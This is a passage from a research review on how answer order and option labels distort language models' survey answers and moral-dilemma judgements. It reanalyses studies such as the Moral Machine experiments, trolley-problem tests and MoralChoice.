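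Opinion surveys are a better test because a model could have a stance on their questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the experiments with about 1,500 questions from the American Trends Panel, a series of US opinion polls. They also used about 2,300 questions from two international sources, Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys and the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and morality. The researchers left out OpenAI's models because of the cost.

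The results were very similar to those for the census. After averaging over answer order, the models' answers were closer to a uniform spread than to the answers of any of the 60 American groups or 60 national populations in the comparison. The models' lack of personal circumstances therefore cannot fully explain the census results.

This also casts doubt on some earlier conclusions about whose opinions models share. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models were closest to the views of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' answers were the most evenly spread across the answer options when compared with those of other income, ideological and religious groups, respectively. A model with nearly uniform answers would therefore look closest to them regardless of what it had learned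 about their opinions.

### Order effects in newer chat models

The 2023 study measured probabilities and drew its clearest conclusions from base models. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested the written answers of nine chat models. They chose 62 questions from the World Values Survey, including some on whether certain acts are morally justifiable, and asked each model every question 25 times. They then asked again with the answer scale reversed, so that "1: Very important" to "5: Not important" became "1: Not important" to "5: Very important".

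All nine models favoured the last option. The effect was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, which chose the same answer over 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. The number labels stayed in place when the answers moved, so this could be a position preference or a label preference.

To compare the models, Rupprecht and colleagues counted the questions on which the spread of answers over the 25 runs was identical before and after the reversal. For seven of the models, the shares were:

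| Model | Parameters | Questions with identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 10% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | about 4 billion | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not published | 69% |

Rupprecht and colleagues see a clear relationship between size and stability across all their prompt changes, including the reversal. Within the Llama family, the 70-billion-parameter model was far more stable under reversal than the three smaller ones. But the 8-billion-parameter model did no better than the 3-billion-parameter model, and the models come from different releases. Outside the Llama family, the relationship is weak. Phi-3.5-mini was about as stable as a Llama model with well over ten times as many parameters, and Mistral 7B was about as stable as Gemini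 1.5 Pro. Differences in training seem to matter at least as much as size here.

Random variation may also account for part of the difference between small and large models. Suppose a model picks one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, regardless of order. Two sets of 25 runs would produce exactly the same counts only about one time in seven. The smaller models in this study gave more varied answers when given the same prompt repeatedly, so they would have scored lower on this measure even without an order effect.

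These models favoured the last option, whereas the 2023 study found that models favoured A, usually the first option. The direction also varies in people, who tend to favour early options when they read a questionnaire and late ones when they hear it. The two studies of models differ in too many ways to identify a cause. The 2023 study used letters and next-token probabilities and included many base models, while this one used numbered scales and the written answers of chat models.

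### A shift of a fifth of the scale

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, measured how far a model's answers move when the answer scale is reversed. They asked Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model that they say has 3.5 billion parameters, 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times each, with the scale reversed in half of the runs. They then converted all the answers on ordered scales to numbers between 0 and 1, flipping the reversed ones so that the same number meant the same opinion.

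The average answer differed by about 0.20 between the two orders, again in the direction of the later options. When Phi-3-mini had to answer as a politically liberal person, its average was 0.48 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed one. When it had to answer as a conservative, the averages were 0.44 and 0.27. Reversing the scale thus moved the overall average several times further than changing the politics of the imagined respondent. (The comparison is rough, because liberal and conservative answers may differ in opposite directions on different questions and cancel out in the average.)

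Williams and colleagues suggest that the model's small size may partly explain the strong effect, but they tested no larger model. They also tested versions of Phi-3-mini further trained on Reddit posts from particular groups, such as Germans or people over 30. The effect varied widely among these versions even though they were all the same size. The shift ranged from 0.13 in the version trained on conservatives' posts to 0.30 in the one trained on older people's posts.

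Slightly larger models also show order effects. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports systematic order effects on 134 four-option questions from American opinion polls in all three models it covers, which have 7, 8 and 12 billion parameters. This size range is too narrow to reveal a trend.

### A value test with a fixed order

Many of the larger models that people use are closed. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a recent value test, includes such models but cannot settle the matter because it kept the options in one order. It gave 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 224 short scenarios with two defensible courses of action. One option in each scenario reflects more secular or more "emancipative" values (those favouring personal choice, equality and having a say). A model's score is the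 share of its answers that choose that option.

An automatic check could identify the option that counts towards the score in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of these (91.5%) it was the second option. A model that favoured second options would therefore appear more secular and emancipative than its stance warranted. The second options were also slightly longer on average and more cautiously worded, so a model might also choose them for their style.

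Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot with the options in both orders found no substantial effect. The records don't include which models or how many scenarios the pilot covered, or how large the measured effects were, so the pilot could have missed a moderate preference in some models. A model's size alone gives little reassurance that it has no such preference. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time.

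The main result of *GYROval* is that the models keep roughly the same ranking when the topic, the model's role, the language or the randomness of the answers changes. This stability does not rule out a position preference. A model that favours the second option in every condition would score higher in every condition, which would make its place in the ranking more stable. Didenko and colleagues plan to retest some of the models with the options in both orders, which would show how often each model's choice flips.

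## The Moral Machine dilemmas, from 7 billion parameters to GPT-4

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Awad and colleagues published its results in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, turned the dilemmas into text and gave them to four language models, which had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Other researchers later found that the two cases were not interchangeable in these texts, so a model that only preferred one label could appear to have moral views.

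In one scenario, the car in Case 1 drives on and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal, sparing the man, woman and boy inside the car. In Case 2, it swerves into a concrete barrier and kills the passengers instead. The question in the prompt is which case is better for autonomous driving.

Takemoto generated 50,000 such scenarios. In most of them the two groups differ in one main attribute (number, species, age, sex, social status or fitness), and many also vary the traffic signal, the need to swerve, or whether a group is inside the car. The models were the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and Llama 2 7B, which Takemoto downloaded in July 2023. GPT-4 received only 10,000 scenarios because of the cost. Llama 2 7B gave a usable answer to about 80% of the scenarios, and the other models to at least 95%. Takemoto left out Llama 2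 13B because it almost never chose a case.

### From choices to a preference score

Takemoto expressed each preference as an *average marginal component effect*, a measure from survey research. For group size, it amounts to this:

score = share of scenarios in which the model spares the larger group − share in which it spares the smaller group.

A model that spares the larger group 80% of the time scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 or −1 means the model always chooses the same side. People in the original experiment scored about 0.6 for sparing humans over pets, 0.5 for the young over the elderly and 0.1 for women over men.

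Three of the four models favoured larger groups, while PaLM 2 leaned slightly towards smaller ones. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain choosing the smaller group, it often answered, falsely, that fewer people would die. GPT-4 strongly preferred larger groups, humans over pets, and people who obey the law. Llama 2 7B also favoured passengers and people of higher status.

The score averages over everything else that varies between scenarios, including which case spares which group. A label preference cancels out of this average only if "Case 1" spares each kind of group equally often.

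### Swapped labels and contents

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, first repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B, using the same settings, and got almost identical preferences. Of the usable answers, 53% were "Case 1" and 47% were "Case 2".

They then presented the same scenarios in three other ways. In one version, they swapped the labels but not the texts, so that the list began with "Case 2". In another, they swapped the texts but not the labels. In the third, they only replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

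A model with stable moral views would spare the same people however the options were labelled. With the labels exchanged, Llama 2 7B strongly favoured "Case 1" whatever it stood for. With the new labels, it chose "(B)" in nearly every usable answer, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed, including those for men over women and the elderly over the young.

This reversal was suspicious because a model that always answers "(B)" ignores the content, so its scores should all be close to zero. Instead, they were large and statistically significant. Oh and Demberg therefore checked how Takemoto's program had distributed the groups over the two cases.

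### How an uneven design creates a moral preference

The distribution was heavily uneven. By Oh and Demberg's count, the larger group belonged to Case 1 in 6,256 of the 8,342 scenarios about group size, or 75%. A model that answered "Case 1" every time would therefore seem to spare the many three times out of four, for a score of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The same calculation for the other main attributes gives such a model a complete moral profile:

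| Attribute | Group that "Case 1" usually favours | Scenarios | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Larger group | 6,256 of 8,342 | 0.50 for the larger group |
| Species | Pets | 6,278 of 8,317 | 0.51 for pets |
| Age | Elderly | 6,385 of 8,456 | 0.51 for the elderly |
| Social status | Higher status | 6,237 of 8,307 | 0.50 for higher status |
| Fitness | Fit people | 6,109 of 8,203 | 0.49 for the fit |
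| Sex | Men | 6,249 of 8,375 | 0.49 for men |

A model that always answered "Case 2" would have the opposite profile. In all 24,831 scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians, passengers were under one case label and pedestrians under the other, so a model that always chose the same label would seem to have an absolute preference for one group.

Most models don't stick to one label completely. Let q be the share of scenarios in which the larger group belongs to Case 1, and s the share of "Case 1" answers from a model that ignores the content. The model spares the larger group with probability qs + (1 − q)(1 − s). Subtracting the probability that it spares the smaller group gives

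apparent preference = (2q − 1)(2s − 1).

The artefact disappears if the design is balanced, which makes q 0.5 and the first factor zero, or if the model uses both labels equally, which makes the second factor zero.

With "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost never chose the first label, so s was near 0 and the formula gives an apparent preference for larger groups of about −0.50, which accounts for the reversed profile. In the original experiment, s was 0.53, so the formula gives only 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. Oh and Demberg also attribute the original preferences to the model's "Case 1" answers, but a share of 53% is too close to half to produce strong scores, unless the model chose "Case 1" much more often in some kinds of scenario than in others.

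### The balanced rerun

Oh and Demberg rewrote the program so that each group was equally likely to belong to either case, then tested eight chat models. All of them date from 2023 and 2024, and newer releases have superseded them. (A later section covers frontier models from 2026.)

The two versions of OLMo, a small open model, answered "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of the scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B was much more even, with 53% "Case 2" and 46% "Case 1". GPT-3.5 was about as even, with 49% "Case 2" and 46% "Case 1". GPT-4 was less even, with 59% "Case 2" and 33% "Case 1", and gave no usable answer in the rest.

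GPT-4 chose "Case 2" in 64% of its usable answers. In a balanced design, only scenarios that flip can cause such a lean, so GPT-4 must have flipped on at least about 29% of scenarios. That minimum assumes it answered "Case 2" in both orders every time it flipped. The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 7% for Llama 3.1 70B.

For four open models, Oh and Demberg measured the changes directly. They count an answer as changed if the model chooses a different scenario text than it did under the original prompt, and they leave out unusable answers. The percentages of changed answers were:

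| Model | Released | Contents swapped, "Case" | Contents swapped, A/B | Labels reversed, "Case" | Labels reversed, A/B | Only separators changed, "Case" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 51.7 | 39.8 | 65.0 | 51.8 | 25.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 78.2 | 70.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 43.1 | 52.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 19.3 | 26.1 | 36.7 | 52.4 | 10.9 |

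When the options' contents swapped places, the 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer less than half as often as any of the smaller ones. The last column gives a rough idea of how much of every figure is random variation. For that column, Oh and Demberg only put double bars between the parts of the prompt, which shouldn't affect a moral choice, but 10.9% of the 70B model's answers still changed. Compared with adding double bars, swapping the contents raised the share of changed answers by about 8 percentage points for the 70B model, 15 for Llama 3 8B and 26 for Llama 2 7B.

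The A/B columns are harder to compare because they also use the original "Case" prompt as the baseline, so they include the effect of changing the labels. Changing the labels alone, with the options in the same order, altered 19.8% of the 70B model's answers.

Mistral 7B doesn't fit the pattern, and its figures are hard to interpret. By Oh and Demberg's definition of a changed answer, the figures point to a position preference, although the paper says the model prefers a certain label. A model that followed a label would choose a different text whenever the labels were swapped, and Mistral did so only 10% of the time. The paper also reports that Mistral fairly consistently preferred humans over pets, which is hard to reconcile with its answers flipping 87% of the time on those scenarios when the contents were swapped. The 78.2% figure is weak evidence for any trend with size.

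### Labels printed in reverse

Size helped much less when the list began with "Case 2" or "(B)". The 70B model changed 36.7% of its answers with the "Case" labels, about as many as Llama 3 8B. It changed 52.4% with the letters, slightly more than the 8B model.

Moving only the labels changed more answers than moving the texts, possibly because a position preference and a label preference can cancel each other out. Suppose a model equally prefers the first position and the label "Case 2". With the labels in their usual order, each text gets one of these advantages, whichever text comes first, but when the "Case 2" label is moved to the first position, the text there gets both.

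Oh and Demberg suggest another reason, that models have rarely seen lists in this order and handle them badly. They tested this with scenarios that have an obvious answer, where one case kills a group of people and the other spares them. With "Case 2" printed first, the 70B model was right 99.97% of the time, so it could read that format well. Confusion about the labels alone therefore can't explain why it changed 36.7% of its answers on the dilemmas.

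When (B) was printed above (A), the 70B model's accuracy on the obvious cases fell from 97.7% to 79.2%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 96.9% to 48.3%, which is no better than guessing. Much of the 52.4% may therefore come from models naming the wrong letter for the option they favour. That would be a failure to use the labels, and little evidence of a preference for one of them.

### Which dilemmas stopped flipping

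The 70B model's lower flip rate could mean a weaker preference for a position or label, or a wider gap between the options. Another analysis by Oh and Demberg helps to separate these explanations. For each main attribute, they selected about 1,000 scenarios in which the groups differed only in that attribute. They compared three answers for each scenario, one to the original prompt and two to an altered prompt, one with "Case" labels and one with letters. A scenario counted as flipped unless all three answers agreed.

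These are the percentages of flipped scenarios when only the separators changed, and when the contents swapped places:

| Attribute | Llama 3 8B, separators | Llama 3 8B, contents swapped | Llama 3.1 70B, separators | Llama 3.1 70B, contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 45 | 64 | 5 | 4 |
| Number | 28 | 75 | 10 | 16 |
| Social status | 48 | 70 | 37 | 39 |
| Age | 31 | 81 | 50 | 73 |
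| Sex | 56 | 74 | 64 | 76 |
| Fitness | 37 | 80 | 47 | 78 |

Three tosses of a fair coin disagree 75% of the time, so figures near 75 are what a model would produce by guessing.

The larger model is far more stable than the smaller one when the choice is between humans and pets or between many and few. Swapping the contents made no difference to its answers about pets. On fitness, sex and age, its answers flipped nearly as often as the smaller model's, and swapping the contents still added 31 points on fitness and 23 on age. If order had almost stopped influencing the larger model, the swap should have mattered little on those attributes too. Instead, the larger model seems to give firm answers to some questions, while order still determines its answers to many others. This comparison covers only one pair of models, from two different releases.

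The flips on fitness don't require Oh and Demberg's conclusion that current models are incapable of complex moral reasoning. If a model gives equal moral weight to an athlete and a large person, the content gives it no basis for choosing between them, and something else has to determine the answer when the prompt demands one. Oh and Demberg themselves argue that models should ideally decline such questions, as Llama 2 13B mostly did. The flips do show that a single answer to one of these dilemmas is weak evidence of what the model favours.

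### A trolley study with almost no flips

A different version of the same dilemmas gave nearly the opposite result. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models and checked how often each kept its answer when the two options changed places. Gemma 2 9B did so 99.0% of the time and Gemma 2 27B 99.2%. For the families with several sizes, the percentages were:

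| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 95.1 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 96.3 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 94.1 | – | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 96.1 | – | 95.1 |
| Qwen 2 (7B, 72B) | 97.1 | – | 98.6 |

The largest model did better than the smallest in four of the five families, but only by one to four points, because even the smallest models had little room for improvement. GPT-3, the oldest of the 19, had the lowest figure, 87.1%. These models also date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them.

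This study and Oh and Demberg's both tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the choice of models doesn't explain their contrasting results. GPT-4 kept its answer in 98.3% of the swaps in this study, whereas its lean towards "Case 2" in Oh and Demberg's implied that at least 29% of its answers would flip.

The prompts were very different. Jin and colleagues described the brake failure in one sentence and listed the groups as short, unlabeled bullet points, such as "a boy" and "an elderly man". They also wrote the start of the model's answer, up to the words "it should save", so the model only had to name a group. In Takemoto's format, the model has to read two long paragraphs that each mention both groups, choose the better outcome, and answer with its label.

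Randomness explains a small part of the difference. Jin and colleagues had each model always give its most probable answer, whereas Oh and Demberg's models chose partly at random. But swapping the contents changed 19.3% of the 70B model's answers, and chance can account for at most about 11 percentage points. The number of attributes that differed isn't the main reason either. Jin and colleagues mostly varied one at a time, but the 70B model often changed its answer even in Oh and Demberg's scenarios where only fitness or only age differed.

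The missing labels are a more likely cause. Zheng and colleagues found on factual tests that removing the option letters eliminated most of gpt-3.5-turbo's preference, and the answer "a boy" has no label to favour. A model could still favour an option for its position in such a list, but there was little sign of this.

The answers could also have stayed stable because the models strongly favoured one outcome over the other, but another of Jin and colleagues' results makes this doubtful. They reworded the introductory sentence in five ways and tested all the versions on Llama 3 8B and 70B in 14 languages. Any two versions led to the same answer only 81% of the time. If a synonym for "brake failure" could change that many answers, many of the choices were probably close, and a strong preference for one position would have flipped them. The position preference was therefore probably weak in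 this format. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which feature of the prompt weakened it.

Refusals may have raised the consistency figures. Jin and colleagues report that newer models often declined to choose, especially on sensitive attributes such as sex, even when the prompt began the answer for them. The researchers don't specify whether refusing under both option orders counts as consistent. GPT-3 refused relatively rarely (12.1% of the time) and also had the lowest consistency, as one would expect if refusals counted.

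### Larger studies with the same scenarios

A month after Oh and Demberg's article appeared, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) extended the original experiment to 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. They generated the scenarios with the 2024 method and kept its prompts. They do not mention balancing the distribution over the cases or testing with the order reversed.

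The main measure is the distance between a model's nine preference scores and those of people. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while most of those with 1 to 8 billion parameters had distances of 1.2 to 1.6. But Llama 3.2 1B was closer to people than the 3B version, and Llama 3 8B (0.8) was much closer than its successor, Llama 3.1 8B (1.6).

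Label preferences could produce part of this trend. In the uneven design, a model that always gave the same label would have a distance from people of at least 1.6 on the six main attributes alone, whichever label it chose. With balanced scenarios, all its scores would be zero, and its distance over all nine attributes would be only about 1.1. A small model that answers by label therefore looks further from human morality than one that answers at random. If larger models rely less on labels, they will appear closer to people even if their moral views are the same.

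The scores of several small models fit this explanation. Gemma 2 2B and 9B favoured smaller groups (−0.4) but also humans over pets (0.6), much like a model that always answers "Case 2". PaLM 2 had the same combination and also leaned towards women, lower-status people and less fit people, as such a model would. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B favoured men and pets, as a model that always answers "Case 1" would. The match isn't perfect, because PaLM 2 favoured pedestrians and the Gemma models favoured passengers. A shared preference for one label would have pushed both in the same direction.

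This objection does not apply to the strongest preferences. The GPT-4 versions scored above 0.9 for larger groups and for humans over pets, and a label preference could produce at most about 0.5 on these attributes. Moderate scores, such as GPT-4's −0.1 on fitness, are the most in doubt.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, has since applied the method to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, most released in 2024 and 2025. The distance from people falls by about 21% with each tenfold increase in size. The distances also vary less among larger models, which Takemoto interprets as more reliable moral judgement. However, the distances would also vary more among small models if those models favoured different labels to different degrees. The study reports no run with the two cases swapped, so it can't distinguish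 between these explanations.

The "Case 1" and "Case 2" prompt is still used in papers such as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which examines whether models' explanations help predict their choices. Vida, Damken and Lauscher took more care with the order in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), randomising which group came first. This keeps a label preference from favouring one kind of group, but it doesn't measure how often answers flip.

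*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) shows how little it helps to correct for a preference for option A after collecting the answers. In its scenarios, A always stood for the larger, younger or higher-status group. The researchers subtracted 0.05, and then 0.10, from every model's share of A answers, and their comparisons between countries hardly changed. But subtracting the same amount from every share keeps the shares in the same order, apart from ties at zero, so this result was guaranteed. The size of the correction was also a guess, and both values were smaller than the imbalances in Oh and Demberg's balanced scenarios, where GPT-4's answers were 14 points from an even split and OLMo's were 46 to 49 points from one.

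## Clear-cut and contested everyday dilemmas

When the options switched positions, Llama 3.1 70B almost always kept its answers about humans and pets but often changed its answers about athletes and large people. MoralChoice, a set of everyday dilemmas, tests that difference more directly because it separates clear moral questions from ambiguous ones. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* and tested 28 models on it.

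Each of the 687 clear scenarios pairs a sensible action with one that breaks a common moral rule. For example, a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down or accelerate. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least two of its three annotators agreed that one action was clearly better. In the 680 ambiguous scenarios, there are reasons against both actions. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

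The ambiguous scenarios are not necessarily close calls, for people or for a model. The annotators did not vote on whether they were close, and *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which reused the scenarios, describes one action in each as closer to common sense. In one scenario, for instance, a driver who has badly injured a deer can end its pain or leave it on the road.

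### Six versions of each question

Scherrer and colleagues asked about every scenario in three forms. In the first, they labelled the actions A and B. In the second, they listed the actions without letters and told the model to repeat the one it chose. In the third, they asked "Do you prefer [action 1] over [action 2]?" and allowed only "yes" or "no". They used both orders of the actions in each form, which made six versions of each scenario.

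The researchers sampled five answers to each version of a clear scenario and ten to each version of an ambiguous one, then estimated how likely the model was to choose each action. Their consistency score compares these probabilities across the versions. In terms of normalized entropy (0 for a certain choice, 1 for an even split), it is

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the averaged probabilities − average entropy of the separate versions).

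A model that always picks the first-listed action does so with probability 1 in every version, but its probabilities average to 50–50 across versions, so it scores 1 − (1 − 0) = 0. A model that chooses at random scores 1, because its probabilities are 50–50 in every version.

The score can stay high even when a model's more likely answer changes with the order of the options. A model that chooses an action with probability 0.82 in one order and 0.38 in the other still scores 0.85. A model that picked the first-listed action 85% of the time in every version, whatever the scenario, would score 0.61, just above the 0.6 threshold that Scherrer and colleagues use for consistency.

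### Model families in 2023

On the clear scenarios, six of the smallest models were less certain of the sensible action than the rest. Three were OpenAI models with an estimated 0.35, 1 and 6.7 billion parameters. They answered each version firmly but gave different answers to different versions, partly because they followed the order of the options. The other three were Flan-T5 and BLOOMZ models with between 80 million and 1.1 billion parameters. They were unsure in every version but passed the consistency threshold, so the order of the options was not their main problem.

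Scherrer and colleagues also calculated the score for order alone. The three small OpenAI models were sensitive to order in all three question forms, and so was text-davinci-001, the largest model in their series. It has an estimated 175 billion parameters, so a 500-fold increase in size did not remove the effect. The researchers do not name its successors, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, among the sensitive models. Those probably had the same number of parameters but different training, which hints that training mattered. However, the researchers name only some of the sensitive models, so the successors may have been sensitive too.

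Seven models had clear preferences even on the ambiguous scenarios, with averages over the six versions equivalent to about an 80–20 split. Answers based on order alone would have averaged 50–50, so order cannot have decided most of these choices. The seven were mostly the larger models in their families. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that most of them had clear preferences because they were trained on human preferences. That would not explain Flan-T5 XL, which has 3 billion parameters and had the same kind of training as the smaller, less decided models in its family. In that family, at least, fewer of the ambiguous scenarios seem to have been close calls for the largest model.

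The models were about as inconsistent on the clear scenarios as on the ambiguous ones, which seems to conflict with the idea that flips happen mostly on close calls. The score may be too coarse to show a difference. In the gap-and-pull model, with a pull of 1, narrowing the gap from 2 to 0 turns a stable answer into a flip but lowers the score only from 0.93 to 0.84. The score also reflects differences between the three question forms.

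### Counting the flips directly

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reversed the option order on 587 clear scenarios and all 680 ambiguous ones from MoralChoice and counted flips. They tested the small Gemma 4, which they call "4B" (4.5 billion effective parameters, 8 billion in total), before and after training it to argue about dilemmas from classic novels. They also tested the original model with four worked examples in the prompt, chosen either at random or to suit the test.

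| Condition | Flips, clear | Flips, ambiguous | Clear scenarios called irresolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.2% | 14.3% | 5 |
| After training | 0.7% | 6.6% | 3 |
| Four random examples | 4.4% | 4.3% | 103 |
| Four targeted examples | 0.9% | 2.1% | 32 |

The starting model flipped about twelve times as often on the ambiguous scenarios as on the clear-cut ones. Some of these flips may be random variation, because the model sampled its answers and the researchers don't report repeating the test with the order unchanged. Random variation would also be greatest on close calls.

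The row for random examples doesn't fit the pattern. With those examples, the model flipped as often on scenarios that are clear to people as on ambiguous ones, and it classified 103 of the clear ones as irresolvable. The examples may have changed how the model interpreted the task.

Targeted examples, without any training, gave the lowest flip rate on ambiguous scenarios, 2.1%. But the model also left 32 scenarios unsettled on which people agree, up from 5, and labeled more of the ambiguous scenarios irresolvable (22.1%, up from 16.0%). A scenario labeled irresolvable in both orders presumably can't count as a flip, so this last increase may explain part of the drop in flips, but it looks too small to explain all of it.

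The trained model's verdicts were steadier but no better. It still sided with the narrator, did worse on fables, and accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5% of advice posts, up from 5.2%). De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt.

The training also did not weaken position preference in general. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments, it flipped on 38.5% of them, up from 29.9% before training. It had probably learned to commit to a verdict on dilemmas, which would widen the gap between the options and reduce flips regardless of any change in position preference.

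### Unsettled verdicts on Reddit dilemmas

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found a similar concentration in everyday conflicts, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B made 129,156 judgments of altered versions of these posts and 35,268 of the originals. The alterations changed the story, not the order of any options, so the results show where verdicts are unstable but do not measure position preference.

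Surface changes, such as removing a sentence or altering the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. When the models judged each original post three times, the three verdicts were not all the same for 8.3% of posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface changes is largely within this noise. But three runs have more chances to disagree than a single altered run has to depart from the usual verdict, so the edits may have had a small effect beyond the noise.

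To find out which posts were unsettled, the researchers had each model judge 200 posts 15 times each. Where a model nearly always gave the same verdict, an alteration of any kind had an estimated 15% to 25% chance of changing it. Where its verdicts varied about as much as a 65–35 split between two verdicts, the chance was 35% to 55%. The correlation between how much a model's verdicts varied on repetition and how often alterations changed them ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, so much of the instability had other causes.

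*Consider, Then Choose* tests option order more directly, though not on moral questions. Models first judged each option separately, so list order could not affect the resulting measure of certainty. The less certain a model was by this measure, the more often shuffling the list changed its answer.

### What an easy set hides

Huang warns that if flips occur mostly in ambiguous dilemmas, a test made up of easy ones will miss most of a model's position preference. At the starting Gemma model's flip rates, a test with nine clear scenarios for every ambiguous one would give an overall rate of 2.5%. An even mix would give about 8%, and ambiguous scenarios alone would give 14.3%.

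Factual tests can hide a preference in the same way. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment by Tamba, who tested every answer order on four commercial models. Tamba could detect a position preference only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the model got too many questions right in every order for a preference to show.

Something similar may have happened in *ABHBench* (2026), a test of moral decisions in which most models showed no statistically significant order effect on any scenario. The exceptions were two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 (9.6% of scenarios) and o3-mini (8.9%). With a 5% significance threshold, a few scenarios would normally reach significance by chance even if order had no effect. The absence of any in most models suggests that most answers never varied, or that each scenario had too few answers for the test to detect much. Unvarying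 answers could mean a weak position preference, but one-sided scenarios would also produce them.

Comparing two sizes of model therefore requires using the same dilemmas for both and counting how many are close calls for each. Suppose 40 of 100 dilemmas are close calls for a small model, which flips on 20 of them, while only 10 are close calls for a large model, which flips on 5. The flip rate falls from 20% to 5%, but both models flip on half of their close calls, so the larger one may be just as prone to follow option order on close calls.

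Human labels can be wrong about which dilemmas are close calls for a given model, as the firm views of some 2023 models on scenarios labeled ambiguous suggest. Repeating a question in a single order can also mislead, because a model with a strong preference for one position or label may give the same answer each time even when it favors neither action. Asking about each action separately avoids both problems. Where probabilities are available, researchers can instead average the log-odds from the two orders, which cancels a constant position or label preference.

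### Both orders in current studies

Some recent studies still report too little about option order. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 scenarios from earlier research on people to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, and reversed the options in a supplementary check. For that check, they report only agreement rates between model versions, such as 82.4% between ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 5, so readers cannot tell how often order changed an answer.

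In the value-ranking study by Wasson and colleagues, from November 2026, each of five models made 21 choices in each order at each of six severity levels, for a total of 60 sets of choices. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking, so that if A was worse than B and B worse than C, A was also worse than C. The model made every choice with at least 90% probability in only 8 sets, 6 of which were GPT-5.2's.

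Reversing the order changed the result in 26 of 30 cases, but one changed pair is enough to change a result, so this count is a poor measure of how many answers flipped. The published rankings show how many pairs flipped at the severity levels where a model had a full ranking in both orders. GPT-5.2 flipped on 4 of 105 pairs. DeepSeek V3.2, which never made all its choices in a set with 90% probability, flipped on 9 of 84. GPT-5.2 was more decisive, so it may have flipped less because it had fewer close calls, but option order could also have had a weaker effect on it.

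Wasson and colleagues warn that averaging over all the sets can create a hierarchy that the individual sets lack. Four of the five models had similar averaged rankings, and the researchers say these matched none of those models' separate rankings. GPT-5.2 is an exception, because its averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave in both orders at the fourth severity level.

By the same count, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick flipped on about 90% of pairs. These reversals are suspiciously complete. At the fifth severity level, reversing the order of the options also reversed Gemini's ranking, except for two neighbouring items. If position decided nearly all of Gemini's answers, its original ranking should reflect little more than which wrong came first in each pair. Yet that ranking is identical to GPT-5.2's for the same option order, and GPT-5.2's answers barely depended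 on position.

An error in matching the answers "1" and "2" to the wrongs they stood for would also reverse a stable ranking. Wasson and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but the probabilities they released could show whether it happened. A model that follows position should favour the same number in nearly every pair, but after a matching error the favoured number would still vary with the content. Without that check, the safer evidence comes from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, for which reversing the order changed the result in 8 of 12 cases.

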